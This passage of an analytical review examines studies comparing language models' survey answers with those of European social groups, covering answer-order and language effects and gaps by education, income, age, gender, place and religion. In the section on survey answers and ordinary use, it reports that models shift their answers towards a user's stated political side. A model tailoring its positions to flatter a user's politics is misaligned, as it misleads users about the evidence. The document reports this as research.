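That conclusion covers only chance variation. The simulation reshuffled answers to identical prompts, so it can't show whether different wording, answer order or language would have changed the results. *Clash of Languages*, the study of 16 languages and 14 topics, suggests that this is the larger uncertainty. Its researchers asked models for short texts and varied the request within each language and topic. The study attributes 88 per cent of all the variation in the models' positions to differences within the same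 model, language and topic. The proportion stayed the same when the researchers turned off the randomness in the models' output, so most of it came from how they phrased the request.

### The order of the answers

In multiple-choice tests, a model may favour an answer because of where it appears. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 43 models on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a census survey on topics such as health insurance and employment, and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each answer letter. Every model was biased towards or against the letter A. Reversing the order of the answers to the question about sex could make GPT-2 appear to represent a population with far too many women.

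When each model's answers were averaged over different orders of the answer options, the models without post-training gave nearly equal probability to every option. GPT-4's answers were the closest to those of real Americans, but they were nearer to the census figures than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, on opinion surveys, models appeared closest to whichever groups spread their answers most evenly over the options. This offers a simpler explanation for some of Santurkar and colleagues' results. Lower-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, the groups closest to the base models, also had the most evenly spread answers in their categories. People over 65, whom the models matched poorly, had the least evenly spread answers of any age group. Those results may therefore be weak evidence of whose opinions the training text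 contained.

The same weakness would favour different groups in Wightman and colleagues' study, because they measure agreement differently. Santurkar and colleagues compare a model's spread of probabilities with a group's spread of answers, so a model without opinions matches an evenly divided group. Wightman and colleagues compare one answer from the model with each person's answer, so an undecided model agrees more with moderate groups than with divided ones. For example, a model that always answers 3 scores 1 with a group that unanimously answers 3, but only 0.76 with an evenly divided group.

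Most of those 43 models are obsolete, but later research still finds order effects. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) changed prompts in seven ways and counted how often four families of open models kept their most common answer. When the order of the options changed, the models kept it in 33 per cent of cases on questions about opinions and values and 49 per cent on factual questions. Rewording the instructions had much less effect, and the models kept their answer in 89 per cent of cases on opinion questions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the answer scale moved a small Microsoft model's average answers by about a fifth of the scale's length, or 0.8 of a point on a five-point question.

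The effect is also hard to predict. Geng, He and Trotta (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?*, reversed the order of the answer options in ESS questions for GPT-3.5. Some results changed markedly and others hardly at all, and neither order was consistently closer to the real survey. Models can also be biased towards particular words. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tended to answer "no" in English, German and Polish, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing, while people tend to agree.

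Wightman and colleagues presented the answer options only in their original order. For all 21 portraits, the scale runs from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at all"), so a model that tends to pick low numbers would seem to endorse every value. Its answers would be closest to those of people who also agree with every portrait.

Liu and colleagues shuffled the order of the answer options for 144 questions from the World Values Survey and recalculated how closely eight models matched each country. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.966 or higher for every model. Individual answers may change a great deal while the ranking of populations stays the same, because the changes partly cancel out over many questions. But these models wrote out a percentage for each option, and most were larger than the models in the other tests. Rankings by country may also be more stable than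 rankings by education or religion, where the gaps are smaller. Wightman and colleagues' rankings would plausibly survive a change of order, and a rerun with reversed scales would be an easy way to check.

### The language of the prompt

The ESS interviews people in the languages of their own countries, while Wightman and colleagues prompted the models only in English. Few Bulgarians or Italians would ask a chatbot about politics in English, so the comparison may not reflect the answers they receive.

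Liu and colleagues found that switching the prompt from English to German raised the average agreement of eight models with Germans from 0.841 to 0.861, although GPT-5's score fell slightly. They also cite Durmus and colleagues, who found that translating questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not bring a model's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages.

The prompt language can matter more than the choice of model. *Clash of Languages* separates systematic differences between models' positions from the noise of individual prompts. Language accounted for 62 per cent of these systematic differences, mostly in combination with the topic, and the choice of model for 12 per cent. All 11 models shifted in similar ways, so averaging over more models would not correct for the effect of language. The study used only one translation of each prompt, so some of this effect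 may come from how the translations were worded.

An average increase in agreement with Germans doesn't show which Germans the models moved closer to. Prompts in German could bring the models equally closer to people with and without degrees, which would leave the education gap unchanged, or they could widen the gap if German text mostly reflected graduates' views. English-only prompts are therefore a larger problem for comparing countries than for comparing groups within them, but they leave some doubt about both comparisons.

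### Survey answers and ordinary use

People seldom ask a chatbot to rate a statement from 1 to 5, and a model's survey answers may be a poor guide to what it writes when they ask it to explain an issue, draft a letter or compare parties. In Barmettler's study of Swiss referendums, models took more centrist positions on concrete laws than on general principles.

The portraits are especially doubtful. A prompt that asks a model to "tell me how much each person is or is not like you" assumes that the model has a self to compare with. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested eight open models on several questionnaires, including the 21-item one from which the ESS portraits come. They compared the results with how likely the models were to express each value when answering users' everyday questions. Models answered questionnaire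 items about the same value consistently, but that consistency disappeared in everyday questions. The items name the value so plainly that a model can recognise it and give the socially approved answer. This casts doubt on nearly half of Wightman and colleagues' questions as evidence about ordinary conversations.

Better questions may not be enough to make a model's self-reports match its behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) replaced human personality items with 300 about things that chatbots do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. The models' self-descriptions had almost no relation to 151 people's ratings of their behaviour (average correlation 0.09), though they were somewhat more accurate about wordiness. The study did not cover politics, where self-descriptions appear to match behaviour more closely.

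*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compared models' multiple-choice and written answers on ten political topics, including immigration, climate policy and LGBT+ rights. Across seven open models, the two kinds of answer correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6 per cent of cases. A questionnaire therefore roughly predicts what a model will write, but it is quite often wrong about a particular topic.

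One reason for the difference is that a forced choice rules out a balanced reply. When researchers let a model complete open-ended sentences, it mostly listed several perspectives, and its answers scored slightly Republican on their measure of partisanship. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) therefore suggests that the left-wing lean in earlier studies may come from the multiple-choice format. That conclusion is too strong to draw from one model, since other models also lean left when they write policy recommendations. Still, a model that discusses both sides of an issue in conversation would be closer to its opponents there than in a survey.

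Users' political cues can also change a model's answers. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues changed only a loaded term, such as replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants", the open models switched sides in 24 per cent of multiple-choice pairs and the three commercial models in 7 per cent. When a prompt described the user as liberal or conservative, the answers moved towards the user's side. The difference between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. Describing the user's education, age, gender or race had little effect.

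A survey score therefore measures the distance between a group's views and a model's answers when it has no information about the person asking. The score is more informative for people who don't reveal their views, because the answers they receive will be nearer to the model's default. Once people reveal their views, they may receive answers much closer to their own.

### A checklist for judging such a study

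1. Compare the exact prompt with the questionnaire that people saw. The wording, the labels and preferably the language should match. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) is a good example: its researchers gave models the human survey's text in the original language, with the answer scale in both its original and its reversed order.
2. Count the questions on each topic, after refusals. If a divide has only one or two questions, the overall score can't test it, however many people took the survey.
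3. Look for separate results by topic, with average answers as well as distances. Without these, there is no way to tell whether a distant group is to the left or the right of the model.
4. Find out how each group would score with a model that has no opinions. If a midpoint or random model produces the same ranking, the study may have measured answer style.
5. Check whether the researchers varied the prompt or only repeated it. Kamal and colleagues recommend reporting how consistent the answers are under each kind of change, and Libovický recommends dozens of samples and more than one measure of similarity.
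6. Convert the gap into scale points before deciding whether it is large.
7. See whether the gap appears within countries, and among people with the same education when the claim is about income, gender or place. An overall average mixes these influences.
8. Look at the models one by one. Ten models that include several versions from the same developer provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones.
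9. Ask for a sample of ordinary conversations on the same topics before applying the result to what users read.

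## Education, income and occupation

Wightman and colleagues found that people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs agreed more with the ten models than other Europeans did. Both the cleavage hypothesis and the status hypothesis predict the result for education. The result for income is harder to explain with the cleavage hypothesis, because Gethin and colleagues showed that more educated people in Western democracies now tend to vote for the left, while people with higher incomes still tend to vote for the right. If models resembled left-wing, culturally liberal voters, richer people should not be closer to them, at least among people with the same education. The income result therefore favours the status hypothesis, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because only one question in the study is about redistribution.

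### The size of the gaps

Agreement rose with financial security on all three of the study's measures: income bracket, how people feel about their household's income, and financial difficulties in childhood. The widest gap, 0.0385, was between people who live comfortably on their household's income and people who struggle most. Agreement also rose with education, with a noticeable increase from a master's degree to a doctorate.

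Wightman and colleagues present the values for the individual groups, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, in charts rather than tables. The width of those intervals can be estimated from the ones for the whole sample. GPT-5.5's overall score has an interval from 0.5809 to 0.5819, which implies that individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.057. A group of 5,000 respondents would then have a margin of error of about ±0.002, and a group of 500 about ±0.005. Chance in the selection of respondents can't explain a gap of 0.0385, but it matters more for the step to a doctorate, because few people have one.

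By the same calculation, the gap of 0.0385 is about two thirds of a standard deviation, so the groups overlap. If scores follow a bell curve, then about two times in three, a randomly chosen person who lives comfortably would be closer to a typical model than a randomly chosen person who struggles would be. With no gap, this would happen one time in two.

The further jump in agreement from a master's degree to a doctorate is a little awkward for the cleavage hypothesis, which gives no particular reason for it. Research on voters mostly contrasts graduates with everyone else, and Hooghe and Marks emphasise a decision that people make in their teens, which people with master's degrees have already made. The jump may occur because researchers write a lot of the text that models learn from. Scientists may also know more than other graduates about the causes of climate change, and so be more likely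 to give the same answer as a model. Another possibility is that people with doctorates are more common in countries where agreement is high. The study doesn't test any of these explanations.

### Could education explain the income gap?

Educated people usually earn more, so richer people might be closer to the models only because more of them have degrees. But education can't fully explain the widest gap. The largest difference between two groups on any of the fifteen characteristics was 0.051, so people with doctorates can be at most 0.051 closer to the models than people with the least schooling.

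Education would account for well under two thirds of the observed gap between people living comfortably and those struggling, even if the two groups differed much more in schooling than they do. Suppose 60 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second had doctorates, and everyone else had the least schooling. If only education mattered, the gap would be at most 0.45 × 0.051, or 0.023.

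Differences between countries could account for much of the rest. People in poorer countries are more likely to say that they struggle, and the average Swede's score was 0.0896 higher than the average Bulgarian's. If a survey covered only these two countries, and Swedes made up 60 per cent of the comfortable people and 20 per cent of the struggling people, the gap between the two groups would be 0.4 × 0.0896, or 0.036, even if money made no difference within either country. Most European countries differ less than these two, so this example is near the upper end, but it shows that a gap in the pooled sample can come almost entirely from differences between countries.

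The income brackets are less open to this objection because the ESS defines them separately for each country, so a Bulgarian in the top tenth is rich by Bulgarian standards. Agreement also rose with income bracket, which suggests that money, or something that goes with it, matters within countries too. But the gap was smaller than for feelings about income, and a fifth of respondents did not report their income.

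How people feel about their income may also partly reflect general discontent. A discontented person might say both that their household struggles and that strangers take advantage of people, so the two answers would correlate without either causing the other.

*What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) combined surveys of 2.13 million people in 155 countries and placed each person on five dimensions of political attitudes. Within countries, the gaps between richer and poorer people, or between those with more and less education, were typically less than a quarter of the country's spread of opinion. The ESS gap of two thirds of a standard deviation is large next to that. The comparison is rough, because the ESS gap measures closeness to a model rather than political position, and it is between groups at the extremes of a scale. Still, it is another reason to suspect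 that differences between countries inflate the ESS gap.

### How trust and personal values could produce the pattern

Even if richer and poorer people in the same country differ in how close they are to the models, the difference may not come from their views on economics. In the table's invented example, poorer people are half a point closer to the models on redistribution, as the cleavage hypothesis predicts, but better-off people are closer on three other sets of questions. The contributions are calculated by weighting all 47 questions equally and assuming that the groups don't differ on the rest.

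| Questions | Difference in distance per question | Contribution to the overall gap |
|---|---|---|
| Redistribution (1) | Poorer people 0.5 of a point closer | −0.002 |
| Gay rights, gender and obedience (12) | Better-off people 0.2 of a point closer | +0.010 |
| Trust in other people (3) | Better-off people 1 point closer | +0.006 |
| Portraits of personal values (21) | Better-off people 0.25 of a point closer | +0.019 |
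| All 47 questions | | +0.033 |

Better-off people are much closer to the models overall than poorer people are, and three quarters of that lead comes from trust and the portraits. Their disadvantage on redistribution barely affects the overall score. The score can therefore rise with income even when models are closer to the poor on redistribution, the question that most directly divides European voters by income.

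The real answers may not follow this pattern, but parts of it are plausible. Ibrahim and colleagues found that in 33 of 44 European and Central Asian countries, highly educated people were less anti-elite than people with only primary schooling. Their measure of anti-elite sentiment combines distrust of institutions with the belief that corruption is widespread. In 36 of 39 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, the highly educated were more anti-elite. In Europe, graduates' greater trust could bring their answers closer to those of models that give trusting answers.

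The table includes only the three ESS trust questions about other people. It omits the two about the European Parliament and the United Nations because they may not have counted towards the scores, since models refused several questions about particular institutions.

The portraits matter more because there are so many of them. When Wightman and colleagues tried to predict how closely individuals agreed with the models on the portraits alone, social characteristics did much better than country for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models. Some aspect of people's social position therefore affects how closely their personal values match those of these models. It may be age or gender rather than education or income, because the study reports only how well all fifteen characteristics together predict agreement.

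Scoring each set of questions separately would show whether the education gap follows a cleavage or status. If it follows a cleavage, the gap should be widest on gay rights and gender, whereas a gap that follows status should be about as wide on portraits with no political content.

A third possibility is that the pattern has no social meaning. *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025) tested whether models could replace survey respondents and found a strong bias on every topic, but the bias varied randomly from topic to topic. A model might resemble graduates on one question and pensioners on the next. The study therefore rejects the idea of a consistent social bias.

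Random biases would partly cancel out in a long questionnaire. Suppose the gap between comfortable and struggling people is typically 0.08 on each question, or 0.4 of a point on a five-point scale, and is equally likely to favour either group. Averaged over 47 unrelated questions, the typical gap would be 0.08 ÷ √47, or about 0.012. If the questions overlap so much that only ten are effectively independent, it would be about 0.025. Chance could produce part of the 0.0385 gap, but probably not all of it.

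Education, income and occupation all point the same way, but this adds little evidence of a steady skew, because largely the same people are well educated, well paid and in white-collar jobs. The similar patterns across ten models don't add much either, since several of the models give similar answers and so aren't independent evidence. Results by question would also test whether the skew is random, because a steady skew should appear on most questions about a subject, while a random one should change direction between neighbouring questions.

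### Occupation and unemployment

Wightman and colleagues write that the results by occupation support "a class conscious interpretation", because people in white-collar jobs were generally closer to the models. The cleavage hypothesis predicts much the same pattern, because production workers are more conservative than office workers on cultural questions. They also have less status, so either difference could explain a gap between the two groups.

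Comparing managers with socio-cultural professionals, such as teachers and nurses, would separate the two explanations better. Small-business owners would also help, since many are well off but culturally conservative.

The study classifies occupations with ISCO-08, which sorts jobs by the kind of work people do. Its broadest level groups teachers and nurses with engineers, lawyers and software developers as "professionals", although Oesch and Rennwald's research suggests that the two sets differ politically. A high average for professionals could therefore come from the teachers, the engineers or both. ISCO-08 also spreads small-business owners across other groups, so a plumber with two employees counts as a craft worker.

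The fifteen characteristics do not include field of study, which Hooghe and Marks consider more important than level of education for green and radical right voting. Occupation could partly replace it, since most nurses, for example, studied nursing. But it would work poorly for managers and office workers, who studied many different subjects.

Unemployed people tended to have low agreement, which fits both hypotheses. They have little economic security, and Teperoglou and colleagues found them more likely than others to vote for parties that want stronger national boundaries. But their deviation varied widely between models. Sampling error can't explain this, because every model was compared with the same respondents. An unemployed person's distance from a particular model is therefore more informative than their distance from "AI" in general. Unemployment is also a weak basis for a claim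 about class, because it is often temporary and affects both recent graduates and redundant factory workers.

### Is the gap the same everywhere?

The cleavage hypothesis also implies that the education gap should be wider in countries where parties disagree more about culture. Wightman and colleagues tested indirectly for such differences. They predicted people's scores with a simple regression, which assumes that a degree makes the same difference in every country, and then with a more flexible method that can detect exceptions. The flexible method predicted scores only moderately better, so they conclude that social differences in agreement are largely similar across Europe.

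This counts slightly against the cleavage hypothesis, but the test could easily miss differences between countries in the education gap. If half the respondents were graduates, and they were on average 0.4 standard deviations closer to a model than the others, education would explain 4 per cent of the variation in scores. If the gap were twice as wide in half of the countries as in the other half, allowing for this would explain less than half a percentage point more. A politically important difference between Denmark and Portugal could therefore have almost no effect on the accuracy of the predictions.

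Countries also differ in how people's social and economic positions are related. Ibrahim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.01 between the two. In the Netherlands it was 0.37, so socially liberal people there tend to be on the economic left and would be close to a left-liberal model on both dimensions. In Hungary it was −0.16, so socially liberal people lean slightly to the economic right and would be close to the model on culture but further from it on redistribution. The same overall gap with the model could therefore have a different political meaning in each country.

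### Other European evidence

Wightman and colleagues describe their study as the first to compare agreement by social characteristics across countries. The nearest precedent is a US study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to people who were both well educated and wealthy. This resembles the European pattern.

In a German study of voting advice, Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 voters on taxes and spending, immigration and climate, along with how much each voter cared about these issues. In a slim majority of cases, Gemini recommended a party whose positions, as rated by experts, were closer to the voter's views than those of the party the voter had chosen. The improvement was significantly larger among voters with little formal education.

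This result doesn't contradict the ESS findings, because Gemini was not given information about anyone's education and did not have to give its own opinion. A model's questionnaire answers can be far from people's views even if the model handles those views well when given them. Gemini was also not among the ten models in the ESS comparison.

Most other recent work compares models with national averages. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o mini how justifiable various actions were, in the languages of each country's survey. The model was stricter than almost every population on cheating on taxes and avoiding fares, while its answers on homosexuality, abortion and divorce clustered around those of Western countries. These differences are a further reason to distrust a single average across subjects, since a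 person who tolerates both gay couples and fare-dodging would be close to the model on the first and far from it on the second.

*Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) compared six small open models with 1,282 people on a Norwegian-language questionnaire about moral judgement. Only three of the models passed a check for answers that ignored the questions. One of them, Google's Gemma 4, put more weight on care and fairness than the average Norwegian but was close to the average on loyalty, authority and purity. The human sample slightly over-represents highly educated people, so if models resemble this group, the comparison makes them look more typical of Norwegians than they are.

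None of these studies compares models' answers on immigration with those of different social groups. EKKE's *AI Large Language Models & Immigration Attitude Surveys (ALIAS)*, a Greek research project, is designed to put immigration questions from the next round of the ESS to several models and compare their answers with those of whole populations. The ESS also records respondents' education and occupation, so the answers could be compared by social group without further interviews.

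### What a reanalysis would do

Wightman and colleagues have already run regressions that include country and all fifteen characteristics, but they report only how much of the variation these explain. The coefficients would show how much education and income matter separately. With the public data and code, a fuller reanalysis could take these steps:

1. Calculate separate scores for redistribution, gay rights and gender, climate, trust and the portraits, and report the direction of each difference as well as its size.
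2. Compare people within the same country, first by education alone and then by education and income together. The first comparison matters because a degree often leads to a better-paid job, so holding income constant removes part of what education does.
3. Sort respondents into Oesch and Rennwald's classes, using the survey's detailed occupation codes and its questions about self-employment. This would separate teachers and nurses from managers, and small-business owners from their employees.
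4. Repeat the comparisons for each model, leaving out one question at a time, to see whether a few questions or one developer's models produce the gaps.

The result for redistribution will be the least precise, since it rests on one question and one answer from each model. If the models agree that governments should reduce income differences, poorer people will probably be closer to them on that question, because they have more to gain from redistribution. The stronger test of the status hypothesis is therefore whether richer people are still closer to the models on gay rights and gender than poorer people with the same education in the same country.

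## Generation, gender, and city and countryside

Age, gender and place of residence fit the cleavage hypothesis less well than education does. If models are near the GAL end, they should agree more with younger people, women and city dwellers. Wightman and colleagues found that the models did not consistently agree most with any one generation, that they agreed only slightly more with women than with men, and that agreement did not change steadily from city to countryside. By place of residence, agreement was highest with people living on farms or in homes in the countryside.

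### Generation

How well a young or an old person's views match a model's depends mainly on which model it is. Averaged over the ten models, agreement was lower for the youngest and oldest generations than for those in between, which fits the status hypothesis that models are closest to people at the peak of their careers. But Wightman and colleagues found that this average combined diverging patterns from the individual models.

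An invented example shows how this can happen. One model's deviations are −0.03 for the youngest generation, +0.01 for the middle one and +0.01 for the oldest. Another model's are +0.01, +0.01 and −0.03. Their averages are −0.01, +0.01 and −0.01, so the middle generation appears closest, although each model is just as close to one other generation.

The ten models diverge by generation, so they do not all share one generational skew. This also counts against causes that should affect all models alike, such as young people writing more of the web. OpenAI's early raters included almost nobody over 65, but if older raters were scarce for all the models, every model should have moved away from the oldest generation.

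The average also depends on which models a study includes. Six of the ten are GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, which give similar answers, so any pattern they share strongly affects the average. The three Claude models differ more from one another, so a new version of a chatbot could be closer to a different generation of people than the old one was.

The portraits of personal values may explain part of the divergence. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports that conformity, tradition and security matter steadily more to older people in ESS data. Six of the 21 portraits measure these values, including one of a person who follows rules at all times. If older people's answers were half a point closer to "very much like me" on each of the six, a model that gave that answer to all six would agree with older people more than with younger people by 6 × 0.5 ÷ 6 ÷ 47, or about 0.011. A model that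 answered "not like me at all" would agree more with younger people by the same amount, even if both models gave the same answers on redistribution and gay rights.

Earlier research found a more uniform skew towards the young. In *The Generation Gap*, Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) asked six models questions from the World Values Survey in thirteen categories, such as religious values and security. They asked each question in eight ways and averaged the answers. For each category, they calculated each model's distance from the average answers of six age groups, ranked the groups from closest to furthest, and measured how steeply the rank rose with age. The slope is 1 if the youngest group is closest and each older group is further away, and −1 if the order is reversed.

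In the United States and China, the models were closer to younger people in most categories. Happiness and well-being was an exception, and the pattern was weaker in Ethiopia and Nigeria. The slope uses ranks, so it doesn't show how large the gaps were. For example, distances of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53, 0.54 and 0.55 give the same slope as distances of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

The models' values were sometimes far from those of every age group. Liu and colleagues suspect that post-training gives models extreme preferences, such as those of a committed atheist. A model that is less religious than any generation will be closest to the least religious one, which in many countries is the youngest. A skew towards young people could therefore arise even if young writers and raters had no particular influence on the model.

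These older results don't contradict the European ones. They come from comparing older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Vicuna 7B, with each group's average answer, whereas Wightman and colleagues averaged newer models' distances to individuals. Running the older method on the newer models would show whether the difference comes from the models or the method.

Newer evidence on models' default answers is scarce. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) uses European survey data, but it tests models told to answer as people of a given age. For default answers, it relies on the finding of Santurkar and colleagues that people over 65 were among the worst-represented Americans. In that study, all nine models also represented widowed people and frequent churchgoers poorly. Since many people in both groups are old, the three results may partly describe the same people.

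Of the divides in the ESS study, generation best fits the random bias described in *Machine Bias*. *Population Fidelity* (2026) points out that this bias varies between models as well as topics. To test the fit properly, researchers would have to check whether a model that is closer to old people on personal values is also closer to them on gender or climate change.

### Gender

Women's average agreement was 0.0095 higher than men's. The direction fits the cleavage hypothesis, since women are more common among GAL voters. Women's agreement was higher for nine of the ten models, and men's was very slightly higher for Claude Opus 4.7.

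The gap between women and men is about 0.05 of a point on a five-point question, roughly a quarter of the gap between people who live comfortably on their income and those who struggle. A randomly chosen woman would be closer to a typical model than a randomly chosen man about 55 per cent of the time, by the same calculation as for household finances.

Wightman and colleagues suggest that the questions on gender equality and gay rights could explain the gap. This is plausible, because the whole gap would be accounted for if women were a fifth of a point closer to the models on each of these eleven questions and no closer on the other 36. But women may not be closer on every question about gender. One is whether women tend to have a better sense of right and wrong than men, and a model that consistently treats the sexes as equal would disagree. Women who agree would be further from the model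 than men who disagree.

*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) also found a small gender gap. It tested four models on two sections of the World Values Survey in which men's and women's answers differ most, and compared how common each model's answers were among the men and the women surveyed. On average, all four models chose answers that were slightly more common among women, by roughly 1 to 5 per cent, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o mini. The gap would probably be even smaller across the whole survey, because men and women differ less in the other sections.

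Neither study reports separate results for young men and young women, who have voted very differently in some recent elections. Geng and colleagues combined gender with year of birth, but they told the models to answer as people with those characteristics, so their results don't show whose views a model's default answers resemble.

Some indirect evidence suggests that no combination of characteristics matters a great deal. The flexible method that Wightman and colleagues used to look for differences between countries could also detect the effects of combinations, such as being both young and female. For every model except Mistral Large, it did little better than the simple regression when it used only social characteristics. They conclude that there don't seem to be large groups whose agreement depends on such combinations.

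As with differences between countries, this test could miss a wide gap between young women and young men. Suppose the gap is 0.03 in the youngest fifth of the sample and 0.005 among everyone else, which averages 0.01. The gap is then six times as wide among the young, but letting it vary by age would explain less than one additional percentage point of the variation in individual scores.

Comparing men and women under 30 directly would be much more sensitive. With 3,000 of each, the margin of error for the gap between them would be about ±0.003. This is easy to calculate from the public ESS data, and the comparison should separate graduates from non-graduates because the cleavage hypothesis predicts the highest agreement among young women with degrees.

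### Place of residence

ESS respondents choose among five descriptions of where they live: a big city, the suburbs or outskirts of a big city, a town or small city, a country village, and a farm or home in the countryside. Wightman and colleagues found no overall pattern in agreement with the models from the most urban group to the most rural. People in suburbs agreed more than people in big cities, and people in the countryside had the highest agreement, 0.0145 above the population average.

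The simple prediction was the opposite. Political attitudes in earlier rounds of the ESS changed gradually from inner cities to suburbs, towns and the countryside, especially in Western Europe. Crulli and Emanuele also found that people in the countryside were more likely to take the TAN side on LGBTQ+ rights and the environment, both of which the 47 questions cover.

The countryside group is too small to represent rural Europe. Voxdash's *Domicile, respondent's description*, a page of 2022 European survey results with the same five categories, reports that 4.4 per cent of people live on farms or in countryside homes and 32.7 per cent in country villages. If villagers' agreement with the models were exactly average, the two groups together would be less than 0.002 above the average. The result therefore shows only that one kind of rural resident is closer to the models than expected. Any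 general claim about city and country depends much more on villagers.

Chance is unlikely to explain this, even for such a small group. If the group makes up a similar share of the ESS sample, it includes about 2,200 people, and the margin of error is roughly ±0.002.

#### Which countries the countryside residents live in

The most promising explanation is that these residents are concentrated in countries where agreement is high for everyone. Agreement was highest in Scandinavia and central Europe, and homes outside villages are probably more common in the Nordic countries than in Bulgaria or Hungary, where rural people mostly live in villages. If so, the "countryside" category partly reflects living in a Nordic country.

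The invented numbers in the next table show that this could even hide a gap in the expected direction. Agreement is high in country A and low in country B.

| Group | Deviation in A | Deviation in B | Share of group living in A | Deviation in both countries together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City dwellers | +0.035 | −0.020 | 40% | +0.002 |
| Countryside residents | +0.025 | −0.030 | 80% | +0.014 |

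In this example, city dwellers are 0.01 closer to the models within each country, as the cleavage hypothesis predicts. In the combined data, countryside residents are 0.012 closer, because most of them live in country A, which is closer to the models. The numbers aren't extreme, since the two countries differ less than Sweden and Bulgaria do.

A heat map in the appendix of the ESS study has the comparison needed to test this. For each country where a group has at least 30 respondents, it shows the group's deviation from that country's average next to its deviation from the European average. Wightman and colleagues draw no conclusion from it about place. Settling the question would require averaging the within-country deviations, with more weight given to countries with more countryside residents. If the result were close to zero or negative, geography would explain the rural lead.

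#### Trust, personal values and missing questions

Countryside residents could also be closer to the models on particular topics. Raising their average agreement over 47 questions by 0.0145 requires about 0.68 of extra agreement in total (47 × 0.0145).

Trust in other people is unlikely to explain the whole result. Only three questions cover trust, so countryside residents would have to be about 2.5 points closer to the models on each of these eleven-option scales. If they were one point closer on each, trust would still account for about 40 per cent of the result. The 21 portraits could explain the whole result more easily, because countryside residents would need to be only 0.2 points closer on each. Geography could still play a part in either case. If Nordic people are more trusting, for example, trust would be part of the reason why a group with many Nordic members agrees more with the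 models.

The missing immigration questions may hide some disagreement between rural people and models, but they can't explain why countryside residents are closer to the models than the average person on the questions that remain. Adding immigration questions might not reverse the result either. If a researcher added six, each with eleven options, countryside residents would have to be 1.25 points further from the models than the average person on every one to cancel out that difference.

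Immigration is also the only explanation here that requires new answers from the models. EKKE's planned project could supply these answers, which researchers could then compare with those of urban and rural people in each country.

#### Who lives in the countryside

The difference between city and countryside may also reflect who lives in each. Education can't explain why countryside residents are closer to the models, since cities have more graduates and graduates agree more with the models. Comparing people with the same education would probably widen the gap.

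Other differences between residents might help explain it. "A farm or home in the countryside" covers farmers and farm workers, but also well-off people who have moved out of a city, and agreement rises with income. Big cities have more ethnic minorities, whose agreement is lower on average, though this effect is probably small. If minority residents scored 0.02 lower than other people, and their share of the population were 20 percentage points higher in a city than in the countryside, the city's average would be only 0.004 lower.

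Researchers can use the ESS data to test all of these explanations by comparing people in the same country with similar education, income and backgrounds. If countryside residents were still closer to the models, the reason could be the place itself or who chooses to live there.

### Time spent online and interest in politics

Models learn from online text, so one might expect them to resemble the people who spend the most time online. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) states the usual expectation that web text favours educated, affluent English speakers and gives less weight to rural people and to opinions expressed offline.

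The ESS results support only part of this. Agreement was highest among people who spend the most and the least time online. Wightman and colleagues suggest that heavy users may have written more of the training text, but they do not explain the high agreement among light users.

Hours online are a poor measure of how much someone writes, because a person can spend all day watching videos. The ESS question also counts time spent online for work, so many heavy users may be office workers, whose agreement is high anyway. Comparing people in the same occupation would show whether internet use matters apart from occupation.

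The light users are probably not the offline population either. The ESS normally asks about daily time online only when a person uses the internet on most days, so many of the 22.5 per cent of respondents without an answer are likely to be occasional users or people who never go online. Their views should be the rarest in web text, but a comparison by hours leaves them out. The ESS also asks everyone how often they use the internet, and comparing respondents on that question would be a better test.

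The pattern was clearer for interest in politics. People who were more interested agreed more with the models, and the gap was largest between them and people who were not at all interested. One possible reason is that interested people write more about politics, so models learn more from their arguments. Another is that interested people tend to have more education, which is itself associated with higher agreement.

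Answer style is a less likely explanation. People with a strong interest in politics may give more extreme answers, which would lower their agreement with models that often answer near the midpoint.

Political interest is not a cleavage, because people who lack it have no shared identity or party, and many don't vote. If they remain further from the models than interested people with the same education in the same country, part of the skew is between people who follow politics and people who don't, whichever party they might support.

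## Religion, minority status and country

Europeans' agreement with the ten models varies more by religious denomination than by any other social characteristic. Wightman and colleagues found that Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, a gap of about a quarter of a point on a five-point question. Muslims had the lowest deviation of any social group, −0.035, which puts Protestants at about +0.016. Roman Catholics and members of other Christian denominations scored lower than Protestants, and more religious people scored lower than non-religious people.

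A randomly chosen Protestant would be closer to a typical model than a randomly chosen Muslim would be about three times in four, by the same rough calculation as for household finances. Countries differ even more, with a gap of 0.0896 between Sweden and Bulgaria. The differences by religion and by country are hard to separate, because few Swedes are Orthodox and few Bulgarians are Protestant.

### Religion or geography?

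The cleavage hypothesis predicts that people without a religion are closest to the models, and the result for religiosity fits this. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the result comes from the questions on gender equality and gay rights, where religious people may hold more traditional views and most models either support equal rights or refuse to answer.

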